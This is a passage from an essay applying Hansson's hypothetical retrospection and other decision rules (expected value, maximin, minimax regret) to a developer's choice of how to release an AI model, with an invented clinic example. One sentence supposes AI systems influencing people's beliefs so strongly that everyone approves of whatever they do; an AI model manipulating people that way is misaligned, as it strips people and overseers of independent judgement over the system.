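The tests can remove bad arguments, but much of the uncertainty remains. AI is vaguely defined, and its effects are hard to foresee. Nordström also points out that governments depend on choices that private companies, which do most of the development, have not yet made.

Nordström accepts that better definitions and agreements to cooperate could reduce some of this uncertainty. She still calls it great because, even then, governments would not know what is possible. This doesn't quite follow, since she defines great uncertainty as several such gaps together, and only one would remain. But she also doubts that anyone could fully settle the boundaries of so complex a problem, and if she is right, her conclusion holds.

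She recommends borrowing from an approach to advising governments that lack the figures a cost-benefit analysis needs. *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* (Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn, 2017) describes how analysts collect the positions in a debate, reconstruct the reasons for each as steps from premises to a conclusion, and check whether the conclusion follows. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn stress that governments often have good reason to act before scientists can supply probabilities.

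Nordström takes two tools from this approach. One is to examine how people frame a decision. The phrase "AI solutions", for example, implies that a problem exists and that AI will solve it. Framing also determines which alternatives people consider, and therefore which branches they examine. If a developer's staff ask only whether to launch in March or April, they will not examine any branch without a launch.

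The other tool is to spread a decision over time. A government can postpone it, as the European Parliament suggested when it invited the European Commission to consider a moratorium on facial recognition by public authorities. Nordström advises against relying on postponement alone. A government can also decide provisionally and reconsider later, which suits a fast-moving technology, though officials may put little effort into a policy they expect to change. The most flexible method is to plan a series of linked decisions, and Nordström wants the criteria for revising them to be set in advance. She suggests starting with rules for AI in public services and leaving rules for AI in general until later.

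Following this advice would give a developer some of the future viewpoints from which to look back. If it planned to give a model to selected users and review the decision after three months, it could imagine receiving bad news by the time of the review. It would then ask whether it could still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, options that publishing the weights would have ruled out.

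### When nobody is left to look back

If the decision-maker has died, perhaps along with everyone else, the imagined evaluator judges the decision in her place. Hansson calls this a heuristic device (an aid to thought) and admits it is an exception to his rule of using only realistic situations.

The exception does little harm to the logic of the procedure, because the decision-maker already has everything she needs for the judgement, whether or not anyone survives. But she loses the concreteness that Hansson hoped to gain by looking back. She can picture the workers injured in a factory fire and the questions they would ask her, but an extinction leaves nobody to picture. She could therefore add a viewpoint shortly before the end, when people who know what is coming could really ask her why she went ahead.

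The device is also useful for futures in which people survive. Hansson introduces it for futures in which the decision-maker is "no longer present as a capable reasoner", and she could lose that capacity without dying. Suppose AI systems influence people's beliefs so strongly that everybody, including her, approves of whatever the systems do. Their approval would be no defence of the original release, and an evaluator with her present standards could still condemn it.

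If everyone dies, the people who would have lived later never exist. Some philosophers think this makes extinction far worse than the deaths alone, while others do not count it as a loss to anyone. The evaluator shares the decision-maker's view on this, so one developer could find a branch harder to defend than another would.

### Futures nobody thought of

The decision-maker can look back only from futures that she has imagined. Hansson writes in a footnote that errors of prediction are unavoidable and affect every decision rule. This is true of expected value too, since nobody can assign a probability to an outcome they have not thought of. But the decision-maker still has a problem when a technology is new. Nordström gives the telephone and the internet as examples of inventions whose effects on society people failed to foresee.

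If nobody could reasonably have thought of a branch, she can say so in her defence. That defence is weaker if she could have found the branch by asking a few more people, because she is then partly responsible for not knowing about it.

Betz goes further and argues that policymakers should anticipate surprises, even though they cannot know what the surprises will be. He separates claims that people have shown to be consistent with everything else they know from claims they have shown to be false. Some claims fall in between because nobody has shown either. A developer with no evidence that its model can do something dangerous is often in this position, and it would be a mistake to treat the ability as impossible. Betz cites Hansson's point that where people draw the line between the possible and the impossible can affect a decision as much as the rule they use to make it.

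A developer can apply this by imagining a branch in which something has gone badly wrong with the model, without specifying what, and nobody had foreseen it. The developer cannot defend itself by citing a precaution against that event, but it can ask whether it would have noticed the trouble early and whether it could have done anything about it. These questions favour a gradual release over a sudden one, and a model that the developer can withdraw over one that anybody can download. They do not always favour delay, which can also have unexpected effects.

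Computers can help widen the search. In robust decision analysis, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed, analysts simulate many futures and look for policies that do acceptably well across them. Betz describes this as a systematic form of hypothetical retrospection. The analysts still decide which events the simulation can produce, so more runs will not reveal an effect they left out.

### Searching in a group

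A group is likely to think of more futures than one person would. In a *convergence seminar*, members of the public discuss different scenarios in groups and then compare what they have learned. Researchers tried the method on nanobiotechnology, which combines nanotechnology with biology, in Visby (Sweden), Sheffield (United Kingdom), Lublin (Poland) and Porto (Portugal). *Experiments with Cross-National Deliberative Processes Within FP6 and FP7* (2013) treats the seminars, along with a card game and another project, as experiments under the European Union's research programmes.

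In each seminar, the participants first split into three scenario groups, which discussed different futures. They then formed three new groups, each with members from all three earlier ones, so that each group included people who had thought about every future. Finally, everyone met for a summary discussion. The researchers wanted to develop and assess the method and to collect advice for future decisions on the technology.

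The participants wanted nanobiotechnology to focus on environmental and medical problems and on the needs of developing countries. Many were worried about equality, and they generally seemed to agree that the public should have more say. They were more divided on how to steer the technology towards useful ends, especially on how strictly governments should regulate companies. A decision about releasing an AI model would probably also cause more disagreement about means than about aims.

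In a questionnaire, participants reported that both the different futures and the other participants' views had influenced their advice. The researchers had designed the method to have these two effects and counted it a success. The answers are evidence that participants took the scenarios seriously, but people can misjudge what has influenced them, and advice can change without improving.

The seminars resemble hypothetical retrospection in that participants consider several branches, and the regrouping makes them weigh each branch against the others before they give advice about the present. But hypothetical retrospection also requires a person to judge a particular choice from within a future. The two influences that participants reported do not depend on this step, since a group can compare three futures without looking back from any of them. The trials therefore support using several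 scenarios and mixed groups more than they support retrospection itself.

A developer could borrow the design by giving three groups different futures, one in which the developer released the model, one in which it restricted access, and one in which it held the model back. The developer would have to add the retrospective question and keep the groups from assuming it should have known their scenarios would happen.

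## What counts as a good defence

Once a decision-maker has found the branches in which her choice is hardest to defend, she needs arguments to defend it there. Hansson left most of the moral content to the people who use his framework, but he outlined several kinds of argument they could use. AI developers favour another argument, that a rival would have released a similar model anyway.

### How likely the branch was

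The factory owner defended buying no sprinklers partly by pointing out that a fire was improbable. Hansson accepts arguments from probability for or against a precaution, so evidence that a fire was very likely would have supported buying the sprinklers. A rough comparison of probabilities may be enough, but the decision-maker can rely more on figures where good ones exist, as they do for road deaths with and without compulsory seat belts.

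"It was very unlikely" is a weaker defence if the developer has to use it often. A 1 per cent chance of a serious accident may sound acceptable for a single release. Over twenty releases with the same independent risk, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. Someone harmed by the twentieth release could fairly ask the developer to defend all twenty.

The estimate may also be wrong. Hansson remarks that experts often overlook this possibility, though for everyone else it may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose a developer's experts put the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000. An outsider thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they designed their tests badly, in which case the true figure would be 1 in 20. She would then put the total risk at 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 6 in 10,000, with more than four fifths of it coming from the possibility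 of bad tests. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer with a low estimate can often strengthen its defence most by letting outsiders check how it reached that estimate.

### Uncertainty and moral leeway

Hansson thinks that uncertainty tends to widen the range of morally acceptable choices. If a man is buying his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday and knows which of two plays she would prefer, he should probably choose that one. If he has very little idea, he may feel free to choose the one he prefers. Hansson calls this *uncertainty transduction*, because uncertainty about the facts carries over into morality.

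Hansson's more serious example is a doctor who can prescribe either of two drugs. According to an expert committee's best estimates, drug A has a 70 per cent chance of curing the patient and drug B an 80 per cent chance. If these figures are well founded and apply to this patient, Hansson thinks there is a good case that the doctor must prescribe B. If they are uncertain, the doctor has a much better claim to make her own choice.

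Hansson leaves the reader to apply hypothetical retrospection to the example. Suppose the doctor prescribes A and the patient stays ill. If the figures were reliable, she has to tell him that she knowingly gave him the drug less likely to cure him. If the committee had relied on a small trial in much younger patients, she can say that she had little reason to think B was better for him and had more experience with A.

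Hansson adds that uncertainty about the estimates weakens the argument for B even if it gives no reason to raise or lower either one. Someone who maximises expected value would object that B is still the better bet. This objection seems right if the doctor has no reason to choose A, since she could hardly explain choosing the drug with the lower estimate. Hansson's principle is more convincing when the doctor has some reason to prefer A, such as her experience, that reliable figures would have outweighed but uncertain ones do not.

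Applied carelessly to AI, the principle would give a developer that tested its model badly more freedom to release it than one that tested it well, because the first developer would have more uncertainty. Hansson's requirement of justified belief rules out the crudest version of this. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, similarly blames a man who points a pistol at someone and pulls the trigger without checking whether it is loaded, even though the pistol turns out to be empty.

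It is harder to judge a developer that has tested thoroughly and still doesn't know whether its model is dangerous. The doctor is unsure which of two drugs, both meant to help the same patient, will do it better, whereas the developer is unsure whether one of its alternatives will seriously harm people who have no part in the decision. Hansson claims only a general tendency and says the moral effects of uncertainty can go in different directions.

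Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the precautionary principle as it appears in international treaties and European law. The principle applies when scientists have reasonable grounds to suspect a danger to health or the environment but cannot show conclusively that it exists. People may then take measures against the danger, and often should. This gives a developer leeway to hold a model back on inconclusive evidence of danger, and reduces its leeway to release the model.

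Hansson's principle probably fits smaller decisions about AI better. Suppose a developer can use either of two filters. In a test, the first blocks 70 per cent of dangerous requests and the second blocks 80 per cent, but the test may not resemble real attacks. The developer could defend choosing the first filter because it refuses fewer legitimate questions. The developer could not defend having no filter by citing the same uncertainty about the test.

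### The right not to be exposed to risk

Everyday morality seldom lets one person's gain cancel another's loss. Hansson therefore proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* right, one that holds unless stronger reasons override it, not to suffer harm to their health or property through other people's actions. He extends this to risk, so everyone also has a prima facie right not to be put at risk of such harm by others. Standard risk-benefit analysis doesn't account for such a right, because it compares total risks with total benefits regardless of who bears the risks and who receives the benefits.

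The right not to be exposed to risk cannot be absolute. Anyone who drives through a town makes its pedestrians slightly less safe, and smoke from a chimney adds to the neighbours' risk of lung disease. Hansson's *exemption problem* is the difficulty of saying when other reasons override the right.

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that solving this problem by ignoring all risks below some probability conflicted with a tradition in which stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that it is implausible to set such a threshold without considering the benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger might be acceptable when driving an ambulance but not when setting off a firework.

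Consent looks more promising, but requiring everyone's actual consent would let any resident veto any car in town. If the same rule applied to an AI release, anyone whom a user might attack could also veto it. A developer that restricts release can get consent from the selected users, but not from the people they could harm.

Even actual consent sometimes does little to justify imposing a risk. Steigleder imagines a worker who accepts exposure to dangerous chemicals because he would otherwise be unemployed and unable to feed his family. His choice may be rational, but it does not entitle his employer to expose him if she could easily make the work safer. Someone who accepts an AI developer's terms because her job requires the model is in a similar but less serious position.

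Some lawyers use the *single owner heuristic*, which asks whether an average, reasonable person would take a precaution if she alone bore all its costs and received all its benefits. This corrects for the common tendency to discount effects on other people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, represents a private AI developer as maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm from the release and χ is the share of that harm the developer bears. If χ is 0.1, the developer disregards nine tenths of the harm. A single owner would have a χ of 1, and would count other people's benefits as well as the profit.

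Hansson considers the test a useful warning sign but too lax. Some people are more cautious than average, and even if most people would accept a risk, that doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on those who refuse. This matters for AI because a developer cannot limit a released model's effects to people who accept the risk.

### Exchanging risks and benefits

Hansson's own solution is that people may expose one another to risks as part of an exchange. A person may drive near others, and in return they may drive near her. The exchange can also involve different kinds of risk. Someone who never travels by car may have to put up with traffic, while his neighbours put up with the smoke from his old wood stove. Hansson considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if this belongs to a wider social arrangement in which people share risks and benefits equitably, and from which she herself gains.

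This criterion suits hypothetical retrospection because the decision-maker compares whole courses of events. In any realistic branch where nobody else is allowed to drive near her, she isn't allowed to drive either, so she has to judge the risk and the benefit together.

Steigleder doubts that the idea of exchanging risks works even for cars. Pedestrians who don't drive get nothing if people have to exchange the same risk, and if people may exchange different risks, it is hard to know whether the trade is fair. He prefers to ask whether the person imposing the risk can control it. A driver who pays attention and follows the rules can be reasonably sure of not killing a pedestrian, so she may drive. A risk of serious harm that nobody can control needs a special justification, and so does one that appears controllable but could harm a great many people.

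People exposed to the risks of an AI release can rarely impose the same kind of risk in return, because hardly any of them could release a frontier model. In exchange for the risk, they get the use of the model, or of things that others make with it. For many people this may be a good trade. A nurse might use the model every day, and her hospital might use it to repair software, so that she gains more than she loses from the fraud it makes easier. It is harder to show that the trade is good for a farmer who never uses AI. She may some day benefit from a medicine that the model helped to discover, but if she lost her savings to fraud next month, the developer would need evidence of that possible benefit to defend the release to her.

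A developer can't defend a particular release just by saying that AI as a whole will benefit everyone. Steigleder makes a similar point about financial markets. He accepts that a market economy needs them and that they endanger people who have nothing to do with them, but he denies that this justifies every risk anyone takes there. Likewise, even if AI is worth having, a particular release could expose people to a danger that contributes nothing to AI's benefits, for instance because the developer skipped a filter to save a week.

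The exchange also has to be equitable, and the developer largely sets its terms. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (Van de Poel, 2025) lists rival criteria for acceptable risk, including one proposed by Maheshwari and Nyholm, under which nobody may gain arbitrary power over which safe options other people have. Someone who benefits overall from a release could still object on this ground if one company can change her risks whenever it likes. The claim of fair exchange currently seems strongest for willing users of a model and weakest for people who don't use it. Developers could make the exchange fairer, for example by giving hospitals and water companies free help with their defences.

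### Answering the person who loses

The disagreement about exchange raises the question of whether to judge an exchange's fairness before or after anyone knows who will lose. *Contractualists*, who hold that an act is right if it follows principles that no individual could reasonably reject, are divided on this. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, so about a thousand children will die.

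Frick judges *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, and so chooses the second vaccine. Whatever happens, the doctors can say that they did what was in each child's best interest at the time. *Ex post* contractualists give full weight to the complaint that some child will almost certainly have afterwards. They choose the first vaccine because death is much worse than a paralysed leg.

Hansson combines parts of both approaches. His decision-maker faces the bereaved parents, as an ex post contractualist would want, but she defends her decision by citing what she knew when she made it, so she could use Frick's defence word for word.

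Rüger argues that the defence would also justify choices it shouldn't. A villain has put 26 hostages in opaque boxes. Someone must choose whether the villain shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will crack and disfigure the people inside. Neither the chooser nor the hostages know who is in which box. Suppose death scores 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10. Each hostage's expected score is then about 9.62 (10 × 25/26) if the villain kills one person and about 9.52 if he disfigures 25, so Frick's view favours the killing. If the boxes were transparent and everyone could see Zeta in the weak one, contractualists of both kinds would save her. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change the choice.

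*Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* offers a reason to treat some such cases differently. If only actual people can have complaints, a complaint that certainly belongs to someone should take priority over one that may belong to nobody. This doesn't help Frick with the hostages, because somebody is certainly in the weak box. It may matter for AI, where a developer can be nearly certain that fraudsters will use the model to rob some people but unsure whether anyone will ever use it to make a weapon. But it would be odd for the developer to neglect the weapon for this reason, since it could kill far more people.

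Frick's defence is also unavailable when some people bear a risk and gain nothing from it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from an aeroplane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of such an injury. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could promise that sum to anyone they injure, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and the injured nothing more. The two schemes have the same expected value for Jeb, so a risk-neutral person judging beforehand has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb after the accident that he was already paid his 50 cents.

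Hypothetical retrospection makes this hard to miss, because the decision-maker has to imagine saying it to Jeb. A developer can give a better answer to people who gain nothing from its model if it arranges, before the release, to compensate those the model harms. Steigleder similarly wants society to act as an insurer when everyone benefits from a risky practice but only a few people suffer from it. A promise of compensation is worth little if the developer might go bankrupt, and it is no use to people killed with the model's help.

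### "A rival would have released it anyway"

Hansson observes that after a serious accident, companies usually either admit that they should have done more or claim that someone else was responsible. A developer that points to its rivals is doing something close to the second. Stated in full, its defence has four premises:

- A rival would have released a model that could do the same damage.
- The rival would have done so soon, with safeguards no better than the developer's.
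- The developer's own release did not make the rival hurry.
- If the harm would have happened anyway, the developer did not wrong the people it harmed.

The first premise depends heavily on whether the rival's model already exists. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model with published weights adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. A developer that has not made this comparison cannot say it was justified in believing its model added nothing. If the rival's model is only a prediction, the developer also needs evidence about the rival.

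"Soon" often means months. Commey reports that, according to figures the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, the leading open-weight models performed as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months in the institute's evaluations between January and September 2025. A few months may be long enough for a hospital to fix its software.

The wait also differs between groups. Commey assumes that if a developer withholds its model, each group gets an adequate substitute at a random time, by theft, from a rival or in some other way. If a group's average rate is λ per year, the probability that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). An immediate release would add that same share of the model's usefulness to the group at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders,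 such as small organisations protecting their own systems.

| Group | Rate per year | Still without a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | near 0 | nearly 100% |

On these assumptions, the developer's premise is more than half true for a state intelligence agency after a year, but almost entirely false for a bored teenager. The defenders' figure favours release, because withholding the model would leave half of them without its capabilities. Commey stresses that nobody has measured these rates, so the table shows what the developer should find out.

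It is difficult for a developer to show that its release did not hurry anyone, because rivals watch one another. In September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies publicly called for a slowdown, and International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that companies had privately discussed creating a new safety body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* suggested that the companies' competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. That supports a developer's prediction that its rivals will carry on even if it waits. But if a developer can discuss a safety body with its rivals, it can also ask them whether they would wait if it did.

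The moral premise is the most doubtful. A locksmith who teaches a burglar to open a particular safe cannot excuse himself to its owner by saying that another locksmith would have done it the next day. The owner had a right that neither of them help the burglar. Someone who thinks that only consequences matter may reply that the first locksmith made no difference. Hansson's framework allows this view, but Hansson himself thinks it matters who exposes whom to a risk.

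The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that even if every release adds only slightly to the risk, the total can grow until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. Steigleder discusses a similar problem with exhaust fumes. One driver who gives up her car does not clean the air, so he looks to governments to regulate all drivers. A frontier developer can likewise say that its restraint alone would not remove the risk, and it then has a reason to support rules for all developers. But it has less of an excuse than the driver, because there are few frontier developers and each one's conduct matters more.

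The best reply to the defence is that a general release isn't justified even if a rival's model is coming. If attackers will soon have these abilities, defenders need them first, and a restricted release could give defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to compare the two policies for a series of frontier models. Under a public release, attackers and defenders both get the newest model. The benefit of giving defenders early access comes from keeping attackers one generation behind.

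Commey's model can be used to estimate how often this would work. Defenders have to finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If they finish at a rate of μ per year and have early access for τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is now the attackers' rate. Suppose defenders need three months on average, so μ is 4, and have six months of early access. With Commey's rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, they succeed about 74 per cent of the time. If a rival's release or some other route would give attackers a substitute within a month on average, λ is 12 and the figure falls to 25 per cent. A developer in that position has a better case for releasing quickly, provided it had good evidence at the time that the rival was so close.

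## One release decision under four decision rules

Suppose a company has trained a model that warns small clinics when a patient's medicines are dangerous to take together. Its testers estimate a 5 per cent chance that the model can also break into the records software these clinics use. If it can, criminals who gain access to it will lock doctors out of their patients' records and demand a ransom. The case and all its figures are invented.

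The company can offer the model to everyone, offer it to forty clinics and monitor their use, or hold it back for a year. Each payoff is the sum of the gains and losses to everyone affected, compared with holding the model back.

| Alternative | Lacks the ability (95%) | Has the ability (5%) | Expected value | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 100 | −1,000 | 45 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
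| Restricted release | 45 | −40 | 40.75 | −40 | 55 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The expected value of general release is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) = 45. For restricted release it is 0.95 × 45 + 0.05 × (−40) = 40.75. A company that maximises expected value therefore releases the model to everyone. A company that follows maximin holds the model back, because every other alternative could turn out worse than 0.

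The company calculates each option's regret by subtracting its payoff from the best payoff in the same column. If the model lacks the ability, the best payoff is 100, so restricted release falls short by 55 and holding back by 100. If the model has the ability, the best payoff is 0, so general release falls short by 1,000 and restricted release by 40. Restricted release has the smallest maximum regret, 55, so the company chooses it under minimax regret.

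The case is useful for comparing the three rules because each gives a different answer. Harsanyi (1975) likewise argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* that theories of justice agree on most everyday questions, so people who want to compare them have to concentrate on the cases where they differ.

### Grading the defences

To apply hypothetical retrospection, the company asks how well it could defend each alternative a year later, in each of the two branches. The patients whose records are at risk are the same patients the model is meant to protect. Here is one set of grades, where 0 means the choice was fully acceptable.

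| Alternative | Lacks the ability | Has the ability | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Restricted release | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holding back | 2 | 0 | 2 |

*General release, and the model has the ability (3).* Criminals have locked the records of hundreds of clinics, and patients have missed treatment. The company can say that the risk was only 5 per cent and that these patients stood to gain from the model. But 5 per cent is high for harm on this scale, and the company will have no good answer when the patients ask why it didn't start with forty clinics.

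*General release, and the model lacks the ability (0).* The clinics got the help they needed and nobody was hurt. A critic may say that the company was merely lucky and deserves a 3 here too, but the choice would not change, because the rule uses only the worst grade in each row.

*Restricted release, and the model has the ability (1).* A criminal stole one clinic's password and locked its records for a few days before the company cut off access. The company can show that it exposed few people and was watching for this kind of misuse. But nobody asked the clinic's patients whether they accepted the risk, so a small violation remains.

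*Restricted release, and the model lacks the ability (0).* Patients outside the first forty clinics were harmed by combinations of medicines that the model would have caught. The company can tell them that it did not yet know the model was harmless and was using those clinics to find out.

*Holding back, and the model lacks the ability (2).* The patients at the forty clinics have also gone without help. The company cannot say that caution required this, because it could have helped them at little risk and learned something about the model.

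*Holding back, and the model has the ability (0).* The company prevented an attack and has nothing to explain.

No alternative is acceptable in both branches, so the company faces a dilemma in Hansson's wide sense. It should choose restricted release, because its worst violation is smaller than that of any other alternative.

The grade of 2 for holding back is probably the easiest to dispute. Many people think a company does nothing wrong by declining to sell something, and they would grade holding back at 0 in both branches. It would then be the only alternative acceptable from every viewpoint, so the company would have to choose it. The 2 is plausible here because the company knew that patients were being injured and had a fairly safe way to protect some of them, but it would not be plausible for a model that writes advertisements.

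### Changing the case

The four rules respond differently when the facts change.

| Rule | Original case | Danger at 6% | Danger at one in a million | Harm falls on people who get no benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | General | Restricted | General | General |
| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
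| Hypothetical retrospection | Restricted | Restricted | General is permissible | Hold back |

Expected value favours restricted release once *p*, the probability that the model has the ability, exceeds about 5.4 per cent. General release is worth 100 − 1,100*p* and restricted release 45 − 85*p*, and these are equal when *p* = 55/1,015. A tester therefore changes the decision if she raises her estimate of *p* from 5 to 6 per cent, or if she puts the harm of an attack at 1,100 instead of 1,000. This sensitivity matters little, because the two alternatives have nearly the same expected value around that point and the company loses little, on average, by choosing the wrong one.

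Hypothetical retrospection has no such point. After an attack, a company that had released the model to everyone would have about as weak a defence whether it had estimated the danger at 5 per cent or 6, so the grades stay the same. But the company also cannot use the method to work out how low the danger would have to be to justify that release.

Suppose better tests put the danger at one in a million. The expected value of general release rises to almost 100. Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, so their results don't change. Under hypothetical retrospection, the company can tell patients after an attack that it had excellent evidence against the danger and that other patients were being injured every week for lack of the model. If this is a complete defence, and the company has allowed for the chance that its tests were wrong, general release scores 0 in both branches and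 is permissible. Restricted release now looks harder to defend if the model is harmless, because the company would have withheld help from most clinics to avoid a remote danger.

The last column concerns who gets hurt. Suppose the clinics' own software is secure, and the software the model might break into is used only in a neighbouring country, where the company does not offer the model. The same number of patients would suffer to the same extent, so the payoffs stay the same, and so does the decision under each of the first three rules.

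The company's defence does change, because it could tell patients at the forty clinics that they had been getting something in return for the risk, but it can't say the same to patients abroad. For them, the release fails Hansson's test of a fair exchange of risks and benefits. Suppose that, if the model has the ability, general release now gets a grade of 4 and restricted release a 3. Holding back still has a worst grade of 2, the lowest of the three, so the company should hold back.

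Hypothetical retrospection also needed new numbers, which came from a fact about the victims that the payoffs leave out. Someone who prefers expected value could include that fact by giving extra weight to harm to outsiders. Restricted release would then have a negative expected value only if the 40 rose above 855, so harm to a patient abroad would have to count over 21 times as much as harm to a patient at home. That makes holding back look extreme. A defender of Hansson could answer that a right not to be endangered for other people's benefit isn't a multiplier. But anyone who finds the factor of 21 absurd has a reason to reconsider whether restricted release deserves a 3. The company might also lower that grade by first paying to repair the foreign software.

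### When the worst case should decide

According to Hansson's *Decision Theory* (1994), John von Neumann proposed maximin for games against an intelligent opponent, and the statistician Abraham Wald extended it to "games against nature", in which the other side is the unknown state of the world. Assuming the worst makes sense against an opponent who will exploit any weakness. The company has such opponents, so it should assume that if the model can break into the records, somebody will use it to do so. But no opponent decides whether the model has that ability, so this reason for assuming the worst doesn't apply to that question.

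Savage (1972) recalls in *The Foundations of Statistics* that Wald frankly gave no argument for extending the rule, saying only that it might appeal to some. The rule is still practical for a company that has no faith in its 5 per cent, because it only requires the company to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the maximin standard for a fair distribution and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. People often cite him in support of maximin, but someone can agree with him that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members live and still think that maximin is a poor way to decide whether to release a product.

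The philosopher Stephen Gardiner made a better case for maximin by limiting its use. He was writing about the precautionary principle, which critics had dismissed on the grounds that anyone with a fanciful worry could use it to stop any activity. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, takes from Rawls three conditions for applying maximin: people lack reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious choice secures, and they face unacceptable outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds from his earlier work that the threats must be realistic, and gives his everyday example of buying insurance. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, observe that more and more writers support this kind of precautionary principle for possible catastrophes.

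The clinics' case does not meet Gardiner's conditions. The company has an estimate of the probability of an attack, though perhaps a shaky one. The patients care a great deal about the potential gains, and while a payoff of −1,000 may be unacceptable, −40 probably isn't. His principle therefore does not support holding back the model. It would support holding back much more strongly if nobody could estimate the danger, the attack could kill thousands of people, and the model's main benefit was to make office work slightly quicker.

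Cass Sunstein objected that the condition about gains confines the principle to trivial cases. He argued that it would not even cover climate change, because cutting emissions costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Gardiner replies that even a large sum can matter little compared with what spending it protects. If people could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for luxury goods, they might not mind the cost much. This seems right, so a developer cannot show that the condition is unmet just by pointing to its own lost revenue. It has to show what other people lose while they wait, which a developer of medical software often could.

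Harsanyi objects to maximin without such limits. In his example, a New Yorker can take a tedious, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago, but to get the Chicago job he has to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a dull job, so under maximin he should stay, however safe flying is and however much he wants to go. He could also never cross a street, because a car might hit him.

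Harsanyi attributes this problem to maximin's lack of *continuity*. A small change in a probability should not drastically change a decision, but under maximin it can when the probability of danger rises from zero to slightly above zero. If the clinics' model certainly lacked the ability, general release would guarantee 100 and maximin would recommend it. If there were even a one-in-a-billion chance that the model had the ability, maximin would require the company to hold back.

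Gardiner can accept all this, because the New Yorker knows that flying is safe and cares about the better job. Harsanyi also claims more broadly that maximin is reasonable only when its expected utility is about as high as the best alternative's. The clinics' case fits this claim, because maximin looks sensible once the danger exceeds 53 per cent, and expected value also favours holding back at that point. But the claim is hard to test in the cases Gardiner cares about, because under his conditions nobody has reliable probabilities for calculating expected value. Harsanyi thought a rational person should maximise expected utility even without them.

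Some writers give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends views of this type and argues that they rest better on a wish to avoid risk than on a dislike of unknown probabilities. A simple older version, which Hansson's textbook describes, is the *optimism-pessimism index*. The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each alternative as

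α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff).

In the clinics' case, α replaces *p* in the expected-value calculation. The company chooses general release if α is below 5.4 per cent, restricted release if it is between that and 53 per cent, and holding back if it is higher. A moderately pessimistic company would therefore choose restricted release. But α represents the company's temperament, not its evidence, so its choice would be the same even if the probability of the danger fell to one in a million.

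Precaution may not correspond to any one rule. *There is no core to precaution* argues this against Gardiner, citing precautionary practices in navigation that cannot be ranked by strength. Monitoring forty clinics and holding the model back are both precautions in the ordinary sense, but only the second counts as one under maximin.

### Minimax regret and its dependence on the list

Supporters of minimax regret can say that it takes lost benefits seriously. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Chisholm and Clarke favoured it as a precautionary rule for this reason, whereas Hansson argued in 1997 that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, as maximin does. He used the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The treatment also harms animals that drink the water. If the lake's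 death scores −12 and the harm to animals −5, the payoffs are:

| Alternative | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin selects doing nothing, because the worst outcome is treating the lake and having it die anyway. Minimax regret selects treatment. Many people would probably call treatment the cautious choice, since it is the only chance of saving the lake if it cannot recover by itself.

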